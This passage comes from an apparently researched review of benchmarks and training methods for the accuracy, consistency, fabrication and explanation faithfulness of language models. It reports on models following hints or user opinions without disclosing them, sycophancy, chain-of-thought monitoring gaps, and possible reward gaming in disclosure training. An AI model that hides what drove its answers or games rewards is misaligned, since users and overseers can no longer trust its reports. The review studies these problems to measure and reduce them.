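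If this explanation is correct, the ranking should be most clearly reversed when the model gets the answer right. The AUROC was indeed 0.333 for right answers, while for wrong ones it was 0.470, which is indistinguishable from chance. The score also ranked explanations backwards in a test with hints, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the genuine explanations there all came from problems the models had solved without help, so removing a step was unlikely to matter. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the hint result supports their explanation but adds little independent evidence against the score.

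Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.651. Ignoring the explanations and labeling every one that accompanies a wrong answer as unfaithful gives 0.696, because 69% of the unfaithful explanations in the benchmark accompany wrong answers. Among wrong answers, none of the automatic scores that Angdembay and colleagues tested did detectably better than chance.

GPT-4o mini, used as a grader, did better than any of them. It read each question and explanation, without the answer key, and rated how unfaithful the explanation seemed. Its AUROC was 0.782 overall, 0.830 for right answers and 0.679 for wrong ones.

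Results also differ between studies. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested early answering with Qwen3. Early answering had an AUROC of 0.77 on FaithCoT-Bench's questions about misconceptions and 0.72 on logic, but only 0.55 on biology. A score related to step removal, called answer tracing, reached 0.58–0.74 on the benchmark's four subjects. The difference from 0.349 could come from the different model, a different version of the score or the opposite choice of whether high or low scores count as faithful. Evaluators need to validate such a score, including its direction, on the model and task they plan to use it for.

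### Training on one score and measuring the others

If all the tests measured the same property, a model trained to improve on one should also improve on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks this with a method called FaithMATE. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and one test scores them. The researchers then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measure how the model's scores on the other tests change.

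They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of questions (OpenBookQA, on school science, and LogiQA) and six scores. Four of the scores come from Lanham and colleagues' edits, and one from unlearning. The sixth, CC-SHAP, compares the words in the question that most affect the answer with those that most affect the reasoning. CC-SHAP took too much computation to use in training, so they used it only for measurement.

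| Trained on | Measured on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four edits | Another of the four edits | 45 of 72 (OpenBookQA), 51 of 72 (LogiQA) |
| One of the four edits | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Edits and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 (OpenBookQA), 23 of 25 (LogiQA) |

Training on one edit failed to improve the score on another in about a third of comparisons. Some conflict between the tests is inherent, because a model that ignored its reasoning completely would score well on paraphrasing, where the answer should stay the same, and badly on added mistakes, where it should change.

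Training on unlearning improved the other scores more reliably, so Sun and colleagues recommend it as the better target. But the gains could be small. On OpenBookQA, training on filler, the edit that carried over best, raised the unlearning score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly.

A higher score can also reflect a change in style. Sun and colleagues read the explanations and found that training on unlearning had made the models state relevant facts more explicitly. This gives the test more to unlearn, but the explanation may still omit the influence that decided the answer. Sun and colleagues use a variant of the unlearning score that measures the proportion of steps whose removal changes the answer, so writing more steps does not in itself raise the score.

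### Whether annotators can judge a hidden process

The AUROC of 0.349 shows that the step-removal score disagrees with human annotators, but not which is right. Annotators, who see only the text, can notice that a step doesn't follow from the one before, but the model may have carried out the missing step without writing it down. They can also miss an unfaithful explanation that reads well. In one of Angdembay and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B fails an algebra problem, then receives a hint and writes a coherent derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. An annotator couldn't tell from the derivation where the answer came from.

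Tutek and colleagues found that participants' ratings of how well individual steps supported the model's answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning those steps on the model. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they excluded steps whose unlearning made the original answer more likely.

Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators of FaithCoT-Bench could probably also see whether each answer was right. A wrong answer may have made the annotators more suspicious of the reasoning, which would partly explain why unfaithful labels are concentrated on wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues reply that their results hold when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness, but this only partly answers the concern, because that label also comes from human annotators.

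The grader model's success has the same limitation. GPT-4o mini and the annotators both judged the written reasoning, so their agreement may partly reflect similar standards for what good reasoning looks like.

Labels based on hints don't need annotators, but they depend partly on chance. Angdembay and colleagues labelled an explanation as hint-induced if the model failed the problem without the hint, solved it with the hint and didn't mention the hint. When they gave the models one more attempt at these problems without a hint, the models solved 59% of them.

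Some evidence suggests that the human labels capture more than the surface of the text. On Llama's wrong answers, a classifier using the model's internal activations separated faithful from unfaithful explanations with an AUROC of about 0.67, while classifiers using only the text did no better than chance. The corresponding result for Qwen was not statistically significant. The Llama result shows only that the activations contain information related to the labels, not that this information played a part in producing the answer.

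Some of the evidence against the editing tests does not depend on annotators. According to Angdembay and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also found AUROCs below 0.5 for related tests on examples with a constructed ground truth, and Zaman and Srivastava found, in a comparison on edited models, that prominent tests often did no better than random scores. Constructed examples may be unrepresentative and editing a model may have side effects, but neither problem comes from annotators mistaking fluent text for faithful reasoning.

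## Which of the four properties lag behind

Suppose a model answers 96% of a set of science questions correctly, and its explanations have a simulatability gain of 0.30, meaning that they remove 30% of the errors an observer makes when predicting its answers. These scores are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that the explanations are worse than the answers. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25% accuracy, while a useless explanation gives a gain of 0. The highest possible scores also differ, since even a perfect explanation can't produce a gain of 1.

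The tests also differ in difficulty. Even within accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the FACTS leaderboard ranged from 46% to 84%, depending on the test. There is a human reference score for the science questions but none for simulatability, which would require people to explain their answers and observers to predict their later ones. Since people's explanations of their own judgements are often unreliable, they might not score much higher than 0.30.

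An evaluator can compare the properties more fairly by scoring several of them on the same responses, following each score over time, or measuring how far each property is from the level a user needs.

### Several properties scored on the same answers

In October 2026 the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark of this kind. Fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

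Full Fact used five criteria, and its overview describes the results in words:

| Criterion | What an answer should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Make accurate claims without hallucination and represent the evidence correctly | Accurate on many questions, but some answers applied the rules of one UK nation to all four |
| Transparency | Convey uncertainty, cite good sources and separate fact from opinion | Uneven attribution of claims to sources |
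| Timeliness | Use current information and recognise when it may be out of date | Old figures and policies presented as current |
| Consistency | Stay materially the same over time and across wordings | Clear failures in a handful of cases |
| Civic responsibility | Be balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation | No model repeated the central falsehood on the sensitive questions |

(Full Fact names a criterion for only some of these findings. The table places the others where they fit best.)

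One mistake can fail several criteria. Researchers asked models when England last won a major football trophy, and several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Each answer of 2022 was inaccurate and out of date, and switching between the two years was inconsistent. A count of failures under each criterion therefore can't show which property is weakest unless it also shows how far the failures overlap.

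Transparency about sources is also different from explanation faithfulness. In some answers, Gemini and Claude gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A link to a government page would let the reader check the figure but, as with the hospital leaflet, wouldn't show whether the model had based its answer on that page. Full Fact's criteria cover accuracy, fabrication and consistency, but not whether an explanation reflects what determined the answer.

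Studies of news answers have a similar gap. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants. According to the newsletter Popular Information, journalists scored each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context, and found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. That figure combines hallucinated details with outdated information, so it doesn't show whether fabrication is a bigger problem than other errors.

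The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. So about 54% failed on bias or sources but had no factual error.

The combined rate is sensitive to grading mistakes because an answer fails if it fails any of the three checks. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, AI judges did the grading and agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. In the worst case, if each check independently failed 14% of faultless answers, 36% of those answers would fail at least one check.

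Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Length may explain part of this, but readers who treat polish as a sign of accuracy will still often be misled.

### LExT and the score that hardly moves

Shailya and colleagues did score faithfulness alongside correctness and consistency. Their LExT score combines plausibility *P*, which is the average of correctness and consistency, with faithfulness *F*:

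LExT = (*P* + *F*)/2 − (*P* − *F*)²/(2(*P* + *F*)) = 2*PF*/(*P* + *F*)

The LExT formula averages plausibility and faithfulness, then subtracts a penalty when the two differ. It simplifies to the harmonic mean, which the lower value affects most. On one dataset, Google's Gemma had a plausibility of 0.79, a faithfulness of 0.23 and a LExT score of 0.36. Raising its plausibility to a perfect 1 would lift the score only to 0.38, while raising its faithfulness by the same amount would lift it to 0.57.

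Faithfulness has three tests:

- A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model judges whether the explanation answers them.
- A larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tested model should switch to that answer.
- The evaluator removes the keywords that the model named as essential, and the model should then reply that it doesn't know.

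The study covered three models trained for medicine (BioMistral, Meditron and MMed-Llama3) and three general ones (Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3.5), all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They explained answers about pain treatment, from a dataset called QPain, and about biomedical research, from PubMedQA. These are the averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores:

| Score | QPain | PubMedQA |
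|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Consistency | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plausibility | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| LExT | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness lowered the LExT scores and was below plausibility for every model on both datasets. Llama 3 had the highest score on QPain, 0.66, and beat all three medical models on both datasets.

Much of the gap comes from the consistency score, which is 1 minus a variance. The variance of a few numbers between 0 and 1 is small, so the score can hardly fall below 0.7. In an example from Shailya and colleagues, the similarity drops from 0.87 on the first attempt to 0.32 on the fifth, where the explanation has become gibberish. If the other three attempts stayed at 0.87, consistency would still be about 0.95.

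The plausibility score is inflated by a component that stays near 0.99 whatever the model does. Comparing faithfulness with correctness alone, instead of with plausibility, reduces the gap from 0.45 to 0.20 on QPain and from 0.34 to 0.03 on PubMedQA. Even that comparison is rough, because correctness here is a similarity score, not the share of right answers.

The faithfulness scores also have problems. Meditron got 0.59 on the keyword test for QPain, which Shailya and colleagues attribute to the model answering "Unknown" by default. They also describe faithfulness as the average of all three tests, but 11 of the 12 published figures match the average of the last two. LExT therefore provides weak evidence that faithfulness lags behind correctness and none that it lags behind consistency.

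### Rates of improvement

Tracking scores over time avoids the need for a common starting point. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released over about 24 months, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of the customer-service test τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

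Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. Overall reliability is the average of three scores:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- *Robustness* is the share of its accuracy that the agent keeps when wording, tools or formats change.
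- *Predictability* is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence.

The study found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. According to the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

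A rise of 44 points in accuracy still can't be set directly against a rise of 0.12 in reliability, since the two scales differ. One rough remedy is to calculate how much of the distance to a perfect score each measure has covered. The table does this for the dashboard's five least accurate and five most accurate agents:

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Share of the gap closed |
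|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.71 | 0.81 | 35% |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 27% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 | 18% |

Calibration (how closely average confidence matches the success rate) kept pace with accuracy, but discrimination (how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, measured by AUROC) did not. An agent's average confidence can match a success rate of about three quarters even if its confidence is no higher on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. The comparison favours accuracy somewhat, because the agents were chosen by accuracy, and it doesn't show a trend over time. But it agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion that calibration has improved noticeably while consistency and discrimination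 have improved little.

The earliest figures from this study are out of date. In March 2026 Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported from the preprint that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one seventh as fast on customer service. The final version reverses the order of the two benchmarks. Between the versions, the researchers added newer models, closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, and corrected the formula for repeated runs. The old formula gave 0 to any task on which the five runs weren't unanimous. The new one is:

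outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

Because consistent failure counts as consistency, this score can fall when an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now solves it in two runs out of five, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55. Some of the apparent lag may therefore come from models reaching the middle of the accuracy range.

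The most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, scores 0.85 for consistency. It would score 1 if it solved the same tasks on every run, and about 0.49 if it had an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Most of its failures therefore recur on the same tasks, but its results on some tasks still vary between attempts.

The measure also treats two different wrong answers as the same outcome, so it can miss inconsistency. The rewording score can miss it too. An agent that solves half the tasks with the original wording, and only the other half after a rewording, gets a perfect score because its accuracy is unchanged.

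Rabanser and colleagues list further limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks and one set-up for each. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

The few repeated measurements of fabrication don't all move in the same direction. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the rate for January 2026 was just over 28%. That round tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online. With only ten claims, a single one that every chatbot repeated would add 10 points to the rate, so part of the change may be due to which false claims were circulating.

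### Distance from the level a user needs

How quickly a property improves does not determine whether it is good enough for a particular use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person who reviews the output can catch some of the failures.

Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan set a much higher threshold for high-stakes work without review. In *New Paper*, a post on their blog AI as Normal Technology, they argue that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before the unpredictability of the remaining errors stopped mattering. The most accurate agent on the dashboard fails 20% of the time, so its error rate would have to fall 200-fold to reach the lower figure and 20,000-fold to reach the higher one. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that agents built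 on language models are on track for this, though they also call the study's findings tentative.

Errors also accumulate when one system feeds another. Kahn describes an analysis by Kwansub Yun and Claire Hast of three medical tools used in sequence: an imaging tool with 90% accuracy, a transcription tool with 85% and a diagnostic tool with 97%. Their combined accuracy was 74%, the product of the three figures. To get 95% from the whole chain, a hospital would need an average of about 98.3% from each tool.

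Users can set levels like these for accuracy, consistency and fabrication by working out how much harm each failure would do. An airline that processes 10,000 refunds a day could decide to tolerate ten mistakes, which means getting 99.9% of refunds right. For explanation faithfulness, it is hard to tell whether a model has reached any given level. *Lie to Me* reports a mention rate for sycophancy hints of 54% from one grader and 97% from the other. If a hospital required models to disclose 95% of such influences, they would fail under the first grader and pass under the second.

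### Comparing the properties in pairs

Consistency lags behind accuracy in agents that carry out tasks in several steps, most clearly when the tasks are open-ended. The reliability study is the best evidence for this because it ran older and newer models through the same tests. The evidence is thinner for everyday factual questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, and its first report can't show a trend. The further assessments it plans over the next year could show one if the questions and marking stay the same.

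Fabrication doesn't lag behind accuracy everywhere. AA-Omniscience's best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in eleven months, which suggests that models now fabricate much less when they answer short questions from memory, although the question set changed in between. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, is more cautious. It found that recall of facts had improved, but that leading models "continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

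Results outside such tests are less favourable. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to models including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the replies with official sources. The models rarely admitted that they didn't know. NewsGuard's rate for January 2026 was still above its 2024 level. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that tools may be hallucinating less but that their remaining errors have become harder to notice. HalluHard gives detailed rates for long answers with citations from 2025 models, but there is no earlier round to compare them with.

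The evidence doesn't show whether consistency or fabrication lags further behind. No repeated study tracks both on the same questions, and progress on one needn't help the other. A model that learns to abstain when unsure will fabricate less, but it may answer a question on some attempts and abstain on others. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made fewer errors that varied but no fewer stable ones, so their wrong answers became more consistent. The reliability study found that agents' confidence has become only slightly better at separating successes from failures, and hardly better at all on GAIA. This is a reason for caution, because an agent that can't recognise its own failures will present some of them as successes.

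Explanation faithfulness is harder to compare with accuracy, because nobody has measured it repeatedly in the same way. Turpin and colleagues (2023), Chen and colleagues (2025), and Dhoot and colleagues (2026) all tested it with hints, but they used different hints, models and scoring methods. A trend line through their results would reflect these changes in method as much as any change in the models. The reported decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra is closer to a trend, but monitorability is a narrower property than faithfulness.

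Scoring faithfulness and correctness on the same responses doesn't settle the question either. In LExT, faithfulness scores are slightly or moderately lower than correctness scores, depending on the dataset. The human labels in FaithCoT-Bench suggest the opposite. Of the 1,303 explanations that Angdembay and colleagues counted, annotators who saw only the text labelled 74% as faithful, while 61% accompanied right answers. Which figure is higher depends partly on the choice of questions, since easier ones would have raised the accuracy.

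Among these studies, only LExT directly compares consistency and faithfulness. Its consistency scores are close to 1 almost by construction, so the comparison doesn't show that either property is clearly ahead.

The main difference between fabrication and faithfulness is how easily evaluators can measure them in new models. An evaluator can ask every new model the same factual questions and count the false answers, as long as the questions don't leak. Repeating a hint test is harder because newer models may follow the hints too rarely to give evaluators enough cases to score.

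## Where improvement effort is directed

Developers rarely disclose how much work they put into each of the four properties. Outsiders can look instead at the results developers publish, the rankings they compete in, the training methods researchers try and the risks companies say they manage. This evidence is indirect, and it may miss even extensive work on a property that is hard to measure.

### What developers report

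Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, compares the results that developers publish for seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, such as GPQA and SWE-bench Verified. Another covers nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", a term that includes fairness, security and factuality. Out of 63 possible results in each table, developers had reported 36 for capability but only 5 for responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two responsible-AI results.

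SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, is the only responsible-AI benchmark on the list that scores any of the four properties. Neither table has a benchmark for explanation faithfulness. The capability table includes a successor to τ-bench, whose pass^k measure reflects consistency, but a tick for that benchmark shows only that the developer published some score, not necessarily one for consistency. The tables therefore can't show whether developers neglect consistency or explanations.

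The count also depends on which benchmarks Stanford HAI chose, since a developer that publishes factuality results on a different test gets an empty cell. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form outsiders can compare. It says that factuality evaluation is maturing, but that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time doesn't exist.

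Developers disclose more in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Mayne and colleagues quoted Anthropic as saying it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* still has a section of about a page on the subject. Anthropic also warns in the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* that the faithfulness of the reasoning users can read is uncertain.

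Some developers try to keep a model's explanations faithful by not training on its chain of thought. Such training could teach the model to write reasoning that a grader rates highly but that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) states that the company has continued to avoid this training, a choice that would not appear in a benchmark table.

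Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists honesty, agentic safety and a broad alignment assessment among its evaluations. Honesty is related to faithfulness, but a model can describe its reasoning wrongly without any tendency to deceive. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises that later card as thorough and open about its limits, but objects that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never appears in the text. It also objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Both cards come from one developer, and they don't show how much work others do.

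### What rankings reward

A composite ranking combines several benchmarks into one number, so its weights affect which improvements help a developer climb. Artificial Analysis publishes one of the best known, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. AA-Omniscience supplies 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H* as fractions, its contribution in points out of 100 is:

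points = 10 × *A* + 5 × (1 − *H*)

A model that always abstains gets 5 points, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half right. By the figures given earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4, so the Index does reward Carbon for abstaining.

However, it can also penalise learning. In the earlier example where Fable 5.1 learns more answers, its accuracy and hallucination rate would both rise. Its contribution to the Index would fall from about 8.4 points to 8.2, although it would answer more questions correctly and fabricate no more often.

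The incentive to guess depends on the model as well. Starting from an abstention, answering one more question raises the expected contribution only if the chance of being right is above:

1 / (1 + 2(1 − *A*) − *H*)

For Carbon this threshold is about 58%, not far from the 50% implied by the net score. For Fable 5.1 it is above 100%, so even an answer given with complete certainty would lower the score slightly.

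The weights have changed several times. AA-Omniscience joined the Index in January 2026, when, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, accuracy and hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. The weights became 8% and 4% in June, and 10% and 5% in September. Fabrication therefore went from half of AA-Omniscience's share to a third. The table applies the first and latest weights to two models' scores from January:

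| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Net score | 13 | 10 |
| Points with weights of 6.25% and 6.25% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Points with weights of 10% and 5% | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Gemini leads on the net score, but Claude leads under both sets of weights. Changing the weights cuts Claude's lead from 1.2 points to 0.4.

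The Index does not score consistency. Artificial Analysis runs some tests three or five times per task but averages the attempts, so the results don't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. These repeated tests make up 55% of the Index, so Artificial Analysis could calculate a consistency score from results it already has. It does use pass^5, which requires success on all five attempts, for AA-AnalystAgent, a separate data analysis test.

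The faithfulness of an explanation doesn't affect the score either. HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%, asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, but the grader compares only the final answer with the key.

Other parts of the Index may also miss fabrications. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Index, has models write documents such as reports from a folder of business files. The graders that apply its rubric see the finished documents but not the sources they cite. They are instructed to judge whether a citation is specific and well formed, not whether the source supports it. A criterion that specifies the correct figure would catch an invented one, but a plausible citation to a nonexistent passage could pass.

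A score's label can describe more than the test measures. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes* assigns 5% of the finance weighting to avoiding fabricated figures or citations. That score comes from AA-Omniscience, whose prompt asks only for a short answer, so it doesn't measure whether models fabricate citations.

### Training models to abstain

To teach a model when to abstain, developers usually mark its answers to a set of training questions and then train it to decline the ones it got wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced the marks with the model's own confidence. They calculated this from the probabilities of the *m* tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer:

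confidence = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

One method ranks the training questions by confidence, then trains the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked ones and to repeat its original answer to the rest. It needs no answer key, yet on six small models its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of training with marked answers.

The table gives the results on 700 test questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming that the untrained models answered almost every question.

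| Model | Share of answers that were wrong, before → after | Questions answered after training | Right answers as a share of all questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71% → 39% | 19% | 29% → 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% → 17% | 28% | 41% → 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 16% | 38% | 56% → 32% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76% → 29% | 8% | 24% → 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66% → 19% | 9% | 34% → 7% |
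| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 18% | 19% | 42% → 16% |

Fabrication fell sharply, but so did accuracy. Qwen3-4B gave almost four fifths fewer correct answers after the training. Its net score would still rise from about −32 to 6 if each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, so whether the training helped depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Asaria and colleagues also report about seven wrong answers avoided for every right answer lost, and wrong answers on 39% of all questions. Neither figure matches the table, where Llama-3.1-8B avoids only about 1.6 wrong answers for each right one it loses, and no model answers more than about 7% of all questions wrongly. The two figures probably come from a less cautious setting, in which the models kept more right answers and many more wrong ones.

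Most of those remaining errors were confident, and these confident errors occurred on 36% of all questions. The method trains the model to repeat them because it treats high confidence as a sign of a right answer. For example, a model that was wrongly confident that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin would be trained further to recommend the combination. Asaria and colleagues tested only short factual questions and trained each model once, so the results may differ for larger models and longer answers.

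Some commercial models have also become more likely to abstain. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, but it is unclear from the comparison which part of OpenAI's training produced the change.

### Training for consistency

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise two answers for disagreeing. Pres and colleagues propose adding a term that scores related answers together:

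objective = ordinary score + λ × consistency score

The consistency score is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't, and λ sets how much weight consistency gets. The developer could instead make consistency a strict requirement, or move the model towards the nearest set of answer probabilities that meets this requirement.

The formula has to include the ordinary score, because a model that always recommends ibuprofen to the warfarin patient is perfectly consistent but wrong. Suppose a model picks paracetamol when the question stands alone and ibuprofen when the user mentions a neighbour who recommends it. If the ordinary score is the share of right answers and λ is the penalty for changing the answer, this model scores 0.5 − λ. A model that picks ibuprofen both times scores 0, so if λ is above 0.5, training favours the model that is always wrong. A model that picks paracetamol both times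 would score 1, but a model that can't learn the right answer may end up giving the same wrong one every time, which semantic entropy can't detect.

Researchers have tried to make models ignore biasing cues by training either their outputs or their internal activations to stay the same when such cues are present. But Pres and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training sometimes increased sycophancy in models built to study such faults. Pres and colleagues argue for this kind of training, though its proposed benefits still need testing on leading models.

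Developers respond to some kinds of inconsistency. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too readily. This is evidence that developers pay attention to sycophancy, which users notice, but not necessarily to disagreements between answers given to different users, which no single user sees.

Pres and colleagues also treat faithfulness as a kind of consistency between what a model does and how it describes what it does. Developers can remove a mismatch by changing either one. If a model follows the neighbour's opinion without mentioning it, they can train it to disclose the influence or to ignore the neighbour. Both would make the explanation match the behaviour, but only the second would improve the advice.

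### Training for faithful explanations

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* takes the first approach and trains models to disclose what influenced them. The researchers used two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and two kinds of change to the question: an inserted word, such as "secretly" in the sentence about Jordan, or a phrase expressing the user's opinion. Each training step works as follows:

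1. The model answers and explains both the original question and the changed one.
2. The researchers check whether the answer changed and whether the second explanation mentions the insertion.
3. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't. Otherwise it earns 0.
4. A reinforcement-learning method compares the rewards within a group of responses and makes the better ones more likely.

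Before this, the researchers tried a simpler method, training the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these predictions and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the influential words in their explanations.

With the reward for disclosure, Phi-CCT also rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. It measures the correlation between whether an insertion influences the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If half the insertions changed the answer and both kinds of mistake were equally common, influence and mention would match in about 83 of 100 cases. The score reached 0.691 on StrategyQA, a question set not used in training.

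The improvement transferred much less well between the two kinds of insertion. Llama showed some transfer from inserted words to user opinions but none in the opposite direction, and Qwen showed none in either. A developer could therefore train a model to disclose inserted words and find that it still leaves out the neighbour's opinion of paracetamol. Similarly, in FaithMATE, training on one faithfulness score often failed to improve another.

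A model could also earn the reward in unintended ways. If only 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, a model whose explanations never mention the insertions earns 80% of the maximum reward, although the correlation between mentions and changed answers is zero. The researchers therefore measured success with Phi-CCT. They also checked whether the models were shortening their explanations to avoid false mentions, or copying large parts of the question to ensure true ones, and concluded that they were not.

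The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A model gets the full reward even if an inserted word makes it switch from paracetamol to ibuprofen, as long as its explanation gives that word as the reason. A developer who used this method would need to reward accuracy separately.

Earlier training methods had different goals. MARIO, for example, rewarded explanations that led another model to the correct answer. That reward could favour a sound textbook account of bleeding risk even if the neighbour's opinion had determined the answer, making explanations more plausible but no more faithful.

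### Trade-offs between properties

Stanford HAI concludes that improving one aspect of responsible AI tends to make others worse. It bases this conclusion on three studies, none of which trained a generative model to improve any of the four properties.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs. Adding random noise during training protected the privacy of the people in the photographs, but reduced fairness and explainability and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Showing the classifiers more varied images improved robustness, explainability and accuracy, but with small losses in privacy and fairness.

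Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 older language models. GPT-4 scored highest for both robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. Comparing finished models can show that no model is best at everything, but it can't show that improving one property harms another. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without the improvement to show that.

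In the third study, Wasif and colleagues (2025) examined joint training by institutions, such as hospitals, that each keep their own data. Stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points and did more harm at hospitals with less data. This loss comes from the noise that protects patients' records, so the study is weak evidence about explanations or fabrication in chatbots.

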